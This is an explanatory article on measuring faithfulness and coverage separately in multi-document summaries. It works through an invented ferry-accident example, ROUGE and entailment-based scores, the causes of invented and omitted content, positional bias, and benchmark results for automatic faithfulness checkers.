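# Measuring faithfulness and coverage separately in abstractive summaries of many documents

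## The two measures and what each counts

Multi-document summarisation means writing one summary of several documents on the same event, topic or question, such as ten newspaper reports of one accident. Statements that the documents do not support lower a summary's faithfulness, and leaving out key information lowers its coverage. A summary can do very well on one measure and badly on the other. In *Embrace Divergence for Richer Insights* (2023), Huang, Laban and colleagues reported that human raters judged about 96% of the sentences in GPT-4's summaries of news stories to be faithful, but found only about 37% of the expected information in the summaries.

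An abstractive summary is written in new sentences, whereas an extractive summary copies sentences from the sources. The new sentences can merge facts from several documents but can also get them wrong. Most abstractive summarisers are pre-trained transformers, which are neural networks that first learn to predict text from a large general collection. Developers then fine-tune them to summarise, or simply prompt them to. Huang and colleagues describe faithfulness and coverage as two major challenges for these summarisers.

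Evaluators use several tools to measure faithfulness and coverage. A reference summary is a human-written summary that they compare other summaries with. An entailment model takes two texts and estimates whether one implies the other, contradicts it or does neither. An LLM judge is a large language model that evaluators prompt to score or compare summaries. For example, they might give it a source and a summary and ask for a score from 1 to 5.

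### Two fractions

Faithfulness is the share of a summary's claims that the source documents support, where a claim is a single checkable statement:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{claims in the summary that the sources support}}{\text{all claims in the summary}}$$

Coverage is the share of the key information that the summary includes. The unit here is the content unit, a single piece of key information that a summary is expected to include:

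$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{content units that the summary includes}}{\text{all content units}}$$

In *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025) use the same fraction for answers drawn from several texts, dividing the number of covered statements by the total number of covered and missing statements.

A claim can lack support because the sources contradict it or because they never mention the matter. *CHI* (2026) counts both as unfaithful. In its example, a financial summary names the right buyer and acquisition but gives the price as $4.2 billion instead of the source's $2.8 billion. Raters can interpret "support" more or less strictly. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) accepts paraphrases and anything a reader can infer from the document.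 In medical notes, a doctor may record a "burning chest sensation" as "heartburn" or as "gastroesophageal reflux disease". *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) treats both as potentially valid, though the second is a diagnosis that the patient never stated. A strict rater would reject that diagnosis and so give the same summary a lower faithfulness score.

To measure faithfulness, an evaluator splits the summary into claims and looks for each one in the sources. To measure coverage, the evaluator starts with a list of important points and looks for each one in the summary. The denominator for faithfulness is the number of claims in the summary, but the denominator for coverage comes from a list that somebody has to construct. Dejl and colleagues call it practically impossible to fix a definite set of facts that a response should contain, and they make the problem tractable by assuming that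 a given collection of texts holds all the key information. Omissions are also harder to locate than unsupported claims because an omitted fact leaves no text to inspect, as Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs point out in *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026).

Faithfulness resembles precision, and coverage resembles recall. But ordinary precision and recall share a numerator, the number of correct items found, whereas faithfulness counts supported claims and coverage counts matched content units. These counts can differ because a supported claim may match no content unit, and a long claim may cover two.

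Either measure alone is easy to satisfy. Maynez and colleagues note that a system could pass any entailment check by copying out the first sentence of a document, since that sentence always follows from the document. Real systems show a milder form of this problem. In *LLM-ReSum*, Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had raters score summaries of patents, and found that models with shorter outputs, such as BART and Pegasus, scored high on accuracy because they invented nothing, but low on coverage because they dropped critical technical details. A system that pasted in every source document would reach full coverage and full faithfulness without summarising anything, so both measures need a limit on length.

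The wording of a question can blur the distinction between faithfulness and coverage. Nguyen and colleagues told their human raters to mark accuracy by whether the source entails everything in the summary, but their prompt for LLM judges asks whether the summary contains "the same information as the original document". A judge that takes this question literally would also penalise omissions, which the separate coverage mark is meant to measure.

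### A worked example

The following articles are invented. Three outlets report a ferry accident over three days.

- Article 1, Monday: "A ferry ran aground off Kelsey Point on Monday with 84 people aboard. It had left Port Arden at 7.10. Lifeboats brought everyone ashore. Six passengers went to hospital."
- Article 2, Tuesday: "The ferry lost steering minutes before it ran aground, its operator Northline said. Northline has suspended the route. It has run the route since 1998."
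- Article 3, Wednesday: "Nobody died in Monday's ferry accident, but nine passengers went to hospital, the health board said. Maritime inspectors have opened an investigation. Volunteers at Port Arden served free tea."

Suppose an editor decides that a good summary should include five content units:

- U1: a ferry ran aground off Kelsey Point on Monday.
- U2: the ferry lost steering beforehand.
- U3: passengers went to hospital. (Articles 1 and 3 disagree on how many, so the unit leaves the number open.)
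- U4: Northline has suspended the route.
- U5: inspectors have opened an investigation.

Summary A reads: "A ferry ran aground off Kelsey Point on Monday. It had left Port Arden at 7.10. Northline has run the route since 1998."

Summary B reads: "A ferry ran aground off Kelsey Point on Monday after losing its steering. Several passengers went to hospital and one died. Northline has suspended the route, and the captain has resigned."

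| Claim | Support in the articles | Content unit |
|---|---|---|
| A1: a ferry ran aground off Kelsey Point on Monday | Article 1 | U1 |
| A2: it had left Port Arden at 7.10 | Article 1 | none |
| A3: Northline has run the route since 1998 | Article 2 | none |
| B1: a ferry ran aground off Kelsey Point on Monday | Article 1 | U1 |
| B2: it had lost its steering | Article 2 | U2 |
| B3: several passengers went to hospital | Articles 1 and 3 | U3 |
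| B4: one passenger died | none; Article 3 contradicts it | none |
| B5: Northline has suspended the route | Article 2 | U4 |
| B6: the captain has resigned | none; no article mentions it | none |

Summary A has a faithfulness of 3/3, or 1.0, and a coverage of 1/5, or 0.2, so it contains nothing false but omits most of the story. Summary B has a faithfulness of 4/6, or 0.67, and a coverage of 4/5, or 0.8. It includes most of the story, but also a death that did not happen.

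The number of supported claims in a summary does not measure its coverage. Dejl and colleagues discuss a recall formula that Wei and colleagues proposed in 2024. It divides the number of verified facts in a response by a preset target K and caps the result at 1. With K set to 5, Summary A would score 0.6, three times its coverage, because the formula counts the departure time as much as the accident.

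### Factuality, relevance and copied words

A claim is factual if it is true, whether or not the source documents state it. If the captain really did resign on Wednesday night, claim B6 would be factual but still unfaithful, because it can't be learned from the three articles. A claim can also be faithful but false, as A3 would be if Article 2 has the date wrong and Northline actually took over the route in 1996.

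Summaries sometimes add true information that is missing from the sources, but this was rare in older systems. In a study by Maynez and colleagues, trained annotators examined one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. They judged 26.9% of the summaries from the best of four systems to be faithful and another 7.8% to be unfaithful but true. More than nine in ten of that system's unsupported additions were wrong. Maynez and colleagues still favour allowing background knowledge that improves a summary, though they report no consensus among researchers. The reasons for judging faithfulness separately from factuality are mostly practical. A rater needs only the source documents to judge faithfulness, while checking factuality requires searching beyond them. A reader who asks what a set of documents contains also may not want outside facts, even true ones.

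Claims A2 and A3 are faithful but of little relevance to a reader who wants to know about the accident. *FFCI* (Koto, Baldwin and Lau, 2020) measures relevance separately as focus, the share of a summary's content that also appears in the reference summary. It scores faithfulness against the source, and focus and coverage against the reference. If the reference contains exactly the five units above, Summary A has a focus of 1/3 and Summary B has a focus of 4/6, the same as its faithfulness. Adding the sentence about free tea to Summary B raises its faithfulness to 5/7 but lowers its focus to 4/7.

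The word "coverage" itself has a second, unrelated use. Grusky, Naaman and Artzi (2018), in *Newsroom*, define extractive fragment coverage as the share of a summary's words that belong to fragments copied from the source:

$$\text{extractive fragment coverage} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{f \in F(A,S)} |f|$$

Here |S| is the number of words in the summary, F(A,S) is the set of word sequences it shares with the article, and |f| is the length of each sequence. A ten-word summary that copies seven words from the article scores 0.7. The measure describes writing style and doesn't check the summary against a list of key information. Summary A takes all 23 of its words from the articles, so its extractive fragment coverage is 1.0, but its coverage of content units is 0.2. Copying also doesn't guarantee faithfulness. Grusky and colleagues warn that copied words in a new order can convey ideas absent from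 the article. In Summary B, the word "died" counts as copied because Article 3 contains "Nobody died".

The score also rises as documents are added, even if the summary stays the same. Summary B borrows 23 of its 31 words, for a score of 0.74. A fourth article containing the word "and", which the other three lack, would raise that to 25 of 31, or 0.81. *A Large-Scale Multi-Document Summarization Dataset from the Wikipedia Current Events Portal* (2020) reports the same effect on real news, with more of the summary's words appearing in the articles as the compilers added to each set.

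Confusing the two senses of "coverage" can lead to an unsupported conclusion. *Faithful or Extractive?* (Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues, 2021) uses the word throughout to mean copying. The researchers trained four versions of one summariser on progressively more extractive examples of headline writing. The share of copied words in the output rose from 50% to 87%, and the share of human judgements that the output was faithful rose from 72% to 89%. A reader who took "coverage" to mean the inclusion of key information would conclude that including more of it makes a summary more faithful, which the experiment did not test.

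### Why word overlap cannot separate invention from omission

ROUGE, for many years the standard automatic score for summaries, measures how many words or word sequences a summary shares with a reference summary. The simplest version, ROUGE-1, uses single words. Write c<sub>S</sub>(w) for the number of times the word w occurs in the summary and c<sub>R</sub>(w) for the number of times it occurs in the reference. The number of matches is

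$$M = \sum_{w} \min\big(c_S(w),\, c_R(w)\big)$$

Recall is M divided by the length of the reference, and precision is M divided by the length of the summary. ROUGE-2 does the same with pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in both texts.

Suppose the reference for the ferry story is these 24 words: "A ferry lost steering and ran aground off Kelsey Point on Monday. Passengers went to hospital. Northline suspended the route. Inspectors opened an investigation." Summary A matches it on 12 words, for a ROUGE precision of 0.52 and a recall of 0.50. Summary B matches it on 19, for a precision of 0.61 and a recall of 0.79. Summary B scores higher on both even though it includes an invented death, so ROUGE precision can't stand in for faithfulness.

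A more controlled comparison keeps the first 20 words of the reference and changes only its last sentence.

| Last sentence | ROUGE-1 precision and recall | Faithfulness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Police arrested two sailors." | 0.83 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| "Volunteers served free tea." | 0.83 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| "Officials began a probe." | 0.83 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

An invention, a trivial but true detail and a good paraphrase all leave the same four words unmatched, and their ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L scores are also equal. The calculation doesn't use the source documents. A summary word that is missing from the reference may be an invention, a supported detail or a synonym, and a reference word that is missing from the summary may indicate an omission or a synonym. A serious error can also have little effect on the score, as in the *CHI* example, where the false price changes a single figure.

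In the study by Maynez and colleagues, 76.9% of the reference summaries, which were single sentences written by journalists, contained something that the article did not support. Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala observe in *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* (2026) that a summary's ROUGE score rises when it agrees with its reference, even if the shared content is absent from the source.

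Overlap is a weak measure even of shared information. In *Understanding the Extent to which Summarization Evaluation Metrics Measure the Information Quality*, Deutsch and Roth (2020) examined summaries of sets of about ten documents. Experts had marked the phrases in these summaries that express the same information (annotations from the pyramid method). On average, only 25% of the ROUGE-1 score came from matches between such phrases, and that figure is an upper bound because they resolved ambiguous matches in ROUGE's favour. The figure was lower still, at 15%, for BERTScore, which compares words by learned similarity of meaning instead of exact spelling. In a separate breakdown with overlapping categories, stopwords such as "the" and "of" accounted for 54.6% of the ROUGE-1 score.

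Overlap scores also have low, or at least unstable, correlations with human ratings. Maynez and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.197 between ROUGE-1 and human judgements of faithfulness, against 0.431 for an entailment model that compared the summary with its source. More recently, Nguyen and colleagues tested 14 metrics on seven datasets. ROUGE-L reached a Kendall's tau (a rank correlation from -1 to 1) of 0.55 on news summaries. BLEU, an overlap score from machine translation, fell to -0.61 on the accuracy of summaries of scientific papers, meaning that more accurate summaries tended to score lower.

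Comparing a summary with its source instead of a reference summary does not help if the result is still a single similarity score. *Focus On Facts* (2026) presents an embedding model trained to reward near-complete retention of facts. Embedding models turn texts into vectors whose closeness indicates similarity. On 1,600 news summaries, the correlation between source–summary similarity and experts' ratings of factual consistency fell from 0.21 before this training to 0.02 after it. According to the paper, this may be because the trained model penalises faithful summaries for leaving out some of the source's facts, which every summary has to do.

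## Why models invent and omit for different reasons

Models invent when they produce likely text that the sources don't support. They omit material when there is too much to fit in a summary, or when they give part of it too little weight. Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024) measured the two failures separately in *From Single to Multi*. They gave five language models 2 to 10 news articles or conversations and asked for a succinct bullet list of everything relevant to one subtopic. As the number of documents grew, the lists included a smaller share of the expected points. The share of listed points that matched no expected point changed by only about 5 percentage points for most models, though it rose by up to 10 for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

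Belem and colleagues examined more than 700 points by hand and found that most errors were off-topic, repetitive or too generic. The rates of unmatched points they report, up to 45% on news and 75% on conversations, therefore overstate how much the models made up.

### Where unsupported statements come from

In 2020 Maynez and colleagues divided unsupported content into intrinsic errors, which distort material from the source, and extrinsic errors, which add material the source does not contain. In the ferry example, "Northline has opened an investigation" is an intrinsic error, because the articles mention both Northline and an investigation, but the inspectors opened it. "The captain has resigned" is an extrinsic error.

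Both kinds of error can begin with the training objective. Developers usually fine-tune a summariser by showing it a source D and a reference summary with words r<sub>1</sub> to r<sub>n</sub>, and adjusting the model to reduce this loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(r_i \mid D, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1})$$

The loss is small when the model gives each word of the reference a high probability. Suppose the reference contains "nine passengers", and the model gives "nine" a probability of 0.2 because it favours "six", which would be a false number. With natural logarithms, that word adds 1.61 to the loss. The penalty is the same if the model gives "inspectors" a probability of 0.2 because it favours "investigators", a harmless synonym. Zhu, Lau and Qi (2024) make the general point in *Factual Dialogue Summarization via Learning from Large Language Models* that this loss works word by word,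 while factual consistency depends on the meaning of whole sequences.

A model trained this way still has to produce a next word when no candidate is very probable. Cao and Wang (2021), in *CLIFF*, found that models tended to give lower probabilities to the first part of a name or number when it belonged to an extrinsic error. In one football summary, the model gave a probability of 0.10 to "Manchester City", which was wrong, and 0.92 to "Wayne", a correct first name that didn't appear in the article. Some extrinsic errors are therefore more like poor guesses than firmly learned falsehoods.

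The reference summaries are a second cause. Most of the BBC references that Maynez and colleagues studied contained details the articles didn't support, because journalists had written them as introductions to the articles. A model trained on such pairs learns to add such details too. The table gives the share of summaries with at least one span of each kind. The extrinsic figures include true additions, which is why the journalists' figure is so high.

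| Writer of the summary | Intrinsic | Extrinsic |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists (the references) | 7.4% | 73.1% |
| Recurrent network that can copy source words | 19.9% | 63.3% |
| Convolutional network | 17.7% | 71.5% |
| Transformer without pre-training | 19.1% | 68.1% |
| Pre-trained transformer | 16.9% | 64.1% |

The systems added outside material (extrinsic errors) slightly less often than their references did, but distorted the source (intrinsic errors) more than twice as often. Imitation of the references could explain much of the added material but not the distortions, which Maynez and colleagues attribute to weak understanding of the document as a whole. The network with a copying mechanism made the fewest extrinsic errors and the most intrinsic ones. Copying limits the words that come from outside the source, but a model can still combine the copied words wrongly.

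Changing the reference summaries can make a model's output more consistent with the source. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo write three new summaries for each training dialogue and trained smaller models on these together with the human reference. The summariser BART's score on AlignScore, an automatic measure of consistency with the source, rose from 0.80 to 0.93 on the DialogSum dataset and from 0.82 to 0.87 on SAMSum, a set of chat dialogues. The training loss was still a word-by-word likelihood, so the improvement came from the change in references.

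Summarising several documents creates more opportunities for intrinsic errors because the model has to work out which details belong together. In the ferry example, Article 1 reports six passengers taken to hospital and Article 3 reports nine. A model that reported fifteen would have added an early count to a later count of the same people. Belem and colleagues tested this kind of matching by asking models only for points that at least two documents shared. The rate of unmatched points rose by an average of 10.47 percentage points on news and 4.20 on conversations. Some of these points could still have been faithful, since the test counted a true detail from a single document as an error, but the models clearly had trouble recognising what the documents had in common.

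The request itself can also lead a model to invent content. In another test, Belem and colleagues asked about subtopics that the documents did not discuss and told the models to answer "No insights found" in such cases. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote a summary anyway up to 79% of the time, and GPT-4o up to 44%. The models became less likely to give that answer as the number of documents grew.

The balance between the two kinds of error has probably shifted since 2020. In *HALoGEN* (2025), 11 of the 17 extrinsic errors (additions from outside the source) found in summaries came from one small model, OLMo 7B Instruct. This small sample suggests that extrinsic errors are now mainly a problem of weaker models.

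### From correcting inventions to counting omissions

Researchers first tried to correct the training objective, and only gradually began to target omissions separately. Cao and Wang trained the summarisers BART and PEGASUS on false summaries as well as correct ones. They made some of the false summaries by replacing names in the reference summaries, and took others from the models' own low-confidence output. They also added a contrastive term to the loss, which rewarded the models for representing correct summaries as similar to each other and different from the false ones.

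Judges then compared the new BART summaries with those from ordinary training, rating informativeness and factual consistency separately. On BBC articles, summaries from the version trained on low-confidence output were more factual in 31.3% of comparisons and less factual in 7.0%, but more informative in only 8.7% and less informative in 13.0%. Reducing inventions therefore did not reliably make summaries more informative, although both ratings improved on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail.

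In *CONFIT*, Tang, Nair and colleagues (2021) sorted the errors in dialogue summaries into eight types, including missing information and "wrong reference", which mostly means naming the wrong person. These two types made up about 45% of the errors in summaries of 19 dialogues by four models. Their training method used different bad examples for each type. To imitate omissions, they deleted 30% of a dialogue's sentences at random and had the model summarise the rest. To imitate wrong references, they swapped nouns within the reference summary. However, they classed missing information as a factual error, so a summary that was only incomplete counted as factually flawed.

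Huang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Swing*, named low coverage and factual inconsistency as two pressing problems in dialogue summarisation and gave each its own training signal. Their method uses an entailment model to compare every sentence of the reference summary with every sentence of the generated one. For a reference sentence r<sub>i</sub> and a generated sentence g<sub>j</sub>, the basic rule is:

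$$\text{link}(r_i, g_j) = 1 \quad \text{if } p(r_i \Rightarrow g_j) > 0.5 \text{ and } p(g_j \Rightarrow r_i) > 0.5$$

Here p is the estimated probability that the first sentence implies the second. Requiring implication in both directions means that linked sentences should contain the same information. The method also joins neighbouring sentences where one sentence in one summary corresponds to several in the other. Unlinked reference sentences count as missing, and unlinked generated sentences count as probably unfaithful.

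For the ferry example in the previous section, a model might write, "Passengers were taken to hospital. Northline has suspended the route. The captain has resigned." The first two sentences link to sentences in the reference summary. The reference sentences about the grounding and the investigation have no link, so they are omissions, and the sentence about the captain is an unsupported addition. One part of the training loss trains the model to produce a repaired summary made of the two linked sentences and the two missing ones. Another part, a contrastive loss, separates the linked sentences from the one about the captain.

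The rule compares the summary with the reference, not with the dialogue, so it can make a faithful sentence look unfaithful. Summary A from the ferry example would get no links, even though the articles support all three of its claims. The reference does not mention the departure time or the history of the route. The sentence about the grounding also gets no link, because it omits the loss of steering and so does not imply the fuller reference sentence. The method also depends on faithful references, and Huang, Singh and colleagues warn that it may not work on the BBC summaries for this reason.

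In human comparisons with *CLIFF* and *CONFIT*, *Swing* ranked first on recall of the reference and faithfulness to the dialogue, but not on precision, the share of its content that was also in the reference. This suggests that much of the material it added beyond the reference was true. In a check of 100 summaries, missing information was still its most common error. In a later comparison by Zhu and colleagues, *Swing* had the same AlignScore as ordinary BART on SAMSum (0.82) and a slightly higher one on DialogSum (0.83 against 0.80), so its gain in coverage is clearer than its gain in faithfulness.

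Kung-Hsiang Huang led both *Swing* and the 2023 study of multi-document news summaries discussed in the previous section. That study cites all three papers when it names faithfulness and coverage as the two major challenges. It borrowed the pairing from work on single articles and single dialogues, and *CLIFF* was mainly about faithfulness.

### Which information gets left out

Models do not always write more when they have more to report. Belem and colleagues set no limit on the number of bullet points, but found that the fall in recall was related to the ratio of points written to points expected, so the lists had not grown as fast as the material.

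Length does not explain every omission, however. Huang and colleagues built a dataset called DiverseSumm from 245 news stories with ten articles each. Summaries are expected to cover questions that different articles answer differently. Each story has an average of 2.49 such questions, with 3.41 distinct answers per question, or about 8.5 answers in all. *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization* (Wan, Vig and colleagues, 2025) reports that a sample of these summaries averaged 203 words in 7.6 sentences. Most of the answers could have fitted into that space, so a lack of room does not account for GPT-4's coverage of only about 37%.

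What a model omits also depends on what it treats as important. A fine-tuned model learns this from its reference summaries, because the loss rewards it for selecting what their writers selected. According to Huang and colleagues, earlier multi-document datasets concentrated on information that the sources agree on. Training on them would do little to teach a model to include an answer found in only one article. The models tested on DiverseSumm were following prompts, so their selections must reflect earlier training or the prompts, and the experiment can't separate the two influences.

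Huang and colleagues used GPT-4 as a judge to check which answers 2023 models included in their summaries. Answers that appeared in more articles were more likely to be included. Models with long context windows, which read all ten articles at once, did better on frequent answers, while models with shorter windows did better on rare ones. This difference may come from the procedure more than from the models. The short-window models first picked five sentences from each article and then summarised the selection, which guaranteed every article some space.

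Coverage was also better for "Why" and "Where" questions, and worst for "How" and "What" questions. Huang and colleagues suggest that articles often answer the first two types directly, while the other two require connecting events and working out their implications. In one of their examples, a summary of articles about insulin prices reported the price cuts in detail but missed most of the expected answers about the effects on the wider healthcare system.

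Larger models covered more. On a five-point scale, Llama-2's average coverage score rose from 2.29 with 7 billion parameters to 2.53 with 13 billion and 2.81 with 70 billion, so even a tenfold increase in size added only about half a point. The score of Vicuna, a long-context family, rose only from 2.00 with 7 billion parameters to 2.02 with 13 billion.

### Position in long inputs

The same study found that the more faithful models drew mostly on the first and last articles in the prompt and little on those in the middle. The less faithful models showed no clear pattern. To measure this, Huang and colleagues scored the summary's faithfulness to each article separately, reasoning that a summary agrees most with the articles it takes most from.

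Wan and colleagues point out that such scores mix faithfulness with coverage. If a summary has five sentences, each taken accurately from a different one of five documents, it scores only 20% against each document despite being entirely faithful. To remove this effect, they matched each sentence to the document that supported it best and used only that score. On four of six datasets, scores still dipped in the middle, so models were less accurate when they did write about the middle documents. This means that position affects invention as well as omission. On DiverseSumm the trend was closer to a straight line, and on the longest inputs Gemini 1.5 Pro did better in the middle than at the ends.

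They also moved the most important documents to different positions and had GPT-4o summarise the material again. The table shows the average faithfulness scores for the three multi-document datasets.

| Dataset | Typical input | Important documents first | In the middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiXScience | 5 documents, 805 words | 67.6 | 62.1 | 68.2 |
| MultiNews | 5 documents, 4,926 words | 90.0 | 89.0 | 90.6 |
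| SummHay | 100 documents, 87,913 words | 62.7 | 66.5 | 84.6 |

The middle was the worst position in the two shorter datasets, though only by a small margin in MultiNews. With 100 documents, the end was far better than any other position. Wan and colleagues think models shift their focus towards the end once the input is long enough. In a separate test, they added documents one at a time, and faithfulness on some datasets fell at first and then recovered.

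Telling GPT-4o to focus on the first or last documents helped somewhat with those documents, but telling it to focus on the middle ones worked less reliably. More elaborate procedures, such as summarising each document separately and merging the results, produced less faithful summaries overall than a plain prompt.

The order of the source documents also affects the metrics. Wan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to judge whether summaries were faithful to their sources, then compared its verdicts with human ones. Changing only the document order moved its balanced accuracy, for which 50% is chance, by 2.4 to 7.8 percentage points depending on the dataset. The largest change was on MultiNews, from 52.2% to 60.0%, but that set had only 90 examples. The researchers recommend checking a summary against each document separately and keeping the highest score, which makes the order irrelevant and was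 nearly as accurate.

Tests on newer models suggest that order still matters, but less. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (Ma, 2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 40 sets of three news articles about abortion, with each set summarised in all six orders. The summaries were closer to whichever article came first, by 0.021 to 0.038 on BERTScore, while the second and third positions did not differ. Order had no significant effect on ROUGE-L or on SummaC, an entailment-based measure of consistency. Because BERTScore is a poor measure of shared information, the BERTScore difference is only weak evidence that the first article contributed more facts.

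Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, placed the one document containing an answer at five different positions among 20. In English, accuracy varied by 2.1 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4, compared with 6.8 for the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B. In Arabic, DeepSeek-V4's accuracy varied by 6.2 points. These were question-answering tests, in which a model succeeds by finding a single passage. A summariser has to weigh all 20 documents against each other, so it could favour some positions even if it can find a fact in any of them.

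## Checking a summary's claims against many documents

An automatic faithfulness check has up to five steps. A program splits the summary into claims, restores any context that the split removed, finds passages in the documents that might support each claim, scores the support, and combines the scores. Many tools skip or merge some of these steps.

### One sentence, step by step

The second sentence of Summary B in the ferry example is "Several passengers went to hospital and one died."

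1. The program, usually a prompted language model, splits the sentence into "several passengers went to hospital" and "one died".
2. It restores missing context, because "one died" gives neither the victim nor the occasion. The claims become "Several passengers went to hospital after Monday's ferry accident" and "One passenger died in Monday's ferry accident".
3. It searches the articles for the sentences most similar to each claim. For the first claim it should find "Six passengers went to hospital" in Article 1 and the opening sentence of Article 3. For the second it should find that same opening sentence, which begins "Nobody died".
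4. A scorer estimates how well each article supports each claim, on a scale from 0 to 1.
5. The program keeps the highest score for each claim, accepts the claim if that score is above a threshold such as 0.5, and reports the share of claims it accepted.

With invented but plausible scores, the last two steps look like this:

| Claim | Article 1 | Article 2 | Article 3 | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
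| Several passengers went to hospital after Monday's ferry accident | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| One passenger died in Monday's ferry accident | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

One of the two claims passes. If the program also classifies the other four claims in Summary B correctly, it reports 4/6, or 0.67, the same as the hand count.

The search in step 3 finds sentences on the same subject as the claim, whether they support or contradict it, so scoring has to be a separate step. Guan (2026), in *Attributable by Construction*, gives the example of "30 killed" and "47 killed", which a model turns into nearby vectors.

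Some evaluators don't split sentences into claims. Following other recent work, *PrefixNLI* (2025) checks each whole sentence against the entire source and reports the share of sentences that pass. Two of the three sentences in Summary B contain an invented claim, so this method would give it 1/3 instead of 4/6.

### How the scorers compute support

Entailment models were an obvious choice for step 4, but early attempts to use them on whole documents failed. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, traced the problem to the length of the texts, since these models mostly learn from pairs of single sentences. In their example, a model gave a probability of 0.91 that a document implied a three-sentence summary, although nothing in the document supported the third sentence. When they split both texts and scored every pair of sentences, the best scores for the three summary sentences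 were 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04. The simpler version of SummaC averages these best scores, which gives 0.67 here:

$$\text{SummaC}_{ZS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \max_{i} E_{ij}$$

E<sub>ij</sub> is the estimated probability that source sentence i implies summary sentence j, and N is the number of summary sentences. Because a single outlier can determine the maximum score for a summary sentence, Laban and colleagues also built SummaC-Conv, which sorts all of the sentence's scores into 50 bins and applies learned weights to the counts.

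They compared the two versions by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported items that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported items that it rejects:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FN} + \frac{TN}{TN+FP}\right)$$

True positives (TP) are supported items that the checker accepts, and false negatives (FN) are supported items that it rejects. True negatives (TN) are unsupported items that it rejects, and false positives (FP) are unsupported items that it accepts. On six datasets of news summaries, SummaC-Conv reached a balanced accuracy of 74.4%, and the simpler SummaC-ZS reached 72.1%.

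Another family of metrics uses question answering. Durmus, He and Diab (2020), in *FEQA*, mask a name or noun phrase in a summary sentence and have one model write a question that the masked phrase answers. A second model answers the question from the source. The score is the F1 overlap between the words of the two answers, averaged over all questions. For the hospital claim, the question might be "Who went to hospital?" The summary's answer is "several passengers" and Article 3's is "nine passengers". The two-word answers have one word in common, so F1 is 0.5 even though the claim is true.

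Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2021), in *QuestEval*, ask questions in both directions. Their precision score works like FEQA:

$$\text{Prec}(D,S) = \frac{1}{|Q(S)|}\sum_{(q,r)\in Q(S)} F1\big(A(D,q),\, r\big)$$

Q(S) is the set of question-answer pairs (q, r) that a model generates from the summary S, and A(D,q) is the answer found in the source D. For recall, the model generates questions from the source and estimates whether the summary can answer them, giving more weight to questions that human summaries tend to answer. QuestEval's score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The table shows how each version correlated with expert ratings of news summaries.

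| Version | Consistency with the source | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Precision only | 0.465 | 0.222 |
| Recall only | 0.305 | 0.376 |
| Combined | 0.420 | 0.392 |

Anyone who wants to measure faithfulness alone would do better with the precision half than with the published combination.

AlignScore replaces the standard entailment model with one trained on 4.7 million examples from seven kinds of task, including question answering and paraphrase detection. It cuts the source into chunks of about 350 tokens (words or pieces of words), scores each summary sentence against each chunk, keeps the highest score per sentence and averages the results (Wang, Kulkarni and Qi, 2024, *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency*). A chunk is long enough for the model to combine neighbouring sentences, which SummaC can't do when it reads them one at a time.

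Wang and colleagues also found that small changes to a claim could cause AlignScore to score it wrongly. It gave 0.97 to a claim about Napoleon's marriage that misspelt Marie Louise as "Mari Louze". The score for a correct claim about mountains fell from 0.98 to 0.02 when "2,000 ft" became "2000 ft". They retrained the model on about a tenth of the data, after cleaning it and adding altered names and numbers. The retrained model gave the two altered claims 0.44 and 0.86.

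*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) is a procedure for the whole check and could use any of these scorers. It splits a text into atomic facts, short statements with one piece of information each, and computes the share that a chosen knowledge source supports. When the source documents are the knowledge source, this share is the faithfulness fraction. Min and colleagues chose small units because 40% of the sentences in ChatGPT's biographies mixed supported and unsupported facts. They checked the biographies against Wikipedia, and state that the score assumes a source whose pieces of information neither conflict nor overlap. Sets of news articles routinely break this assumption. In the ferry example, articles 1 and 3 both describe the accident but disagree on the number of injured.

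*MiniCheck* (2024) introduced small models trained to check claims against documents. To make the training data, GPT-3.5 split a human-written claim into atomic facts. For each fact, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that supported it only when combined. GPT-4 then wrote one document that included all these sentences and other documents that each left one out. The full document therefore supported the claim while nearly identical ones did not, so the model had to learn to check every fact and to combine sentences. A second set of examples came from removing sentences one at a time from real documents. The two sets totaled only 14,000 examples.

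### Results on recent benchmarks

The main benchmark for these checkers is LLM-AggreFact, which was introduced with MiniCheck. It collects claims that human annotators have labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. It began with ten datasets and now has eleven. According to *GauntletScore* (2026), the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard averages balanced accuracy over the datasets with equal weights. The table combines results from 2024 with later ones from *ThinknCheck* (2026), which trained a one-billion-parameter model to write out its reasoning before each verdict.

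| Checker | Balanced accuracy | Reported in |
|---|---|---|
| SummaC-Conv | 62.1% | *MiniCheck* |
| SummaC, simpler version | 67.9% | *MiniCheck* |
| AlignScore | 70.4% | both |
| MiniCheck, 770 million parameters | 74.7% | *MiniCheck* |
| GPT-4 | 75.3% | both |
| GPT-4o | 75.9% | *ThinknCheck* |
| MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters | 77.4% | *ThinknCheck* |
| ThinknCheck, 1 billion parameters | 78.1% | *ThinknCheck* |

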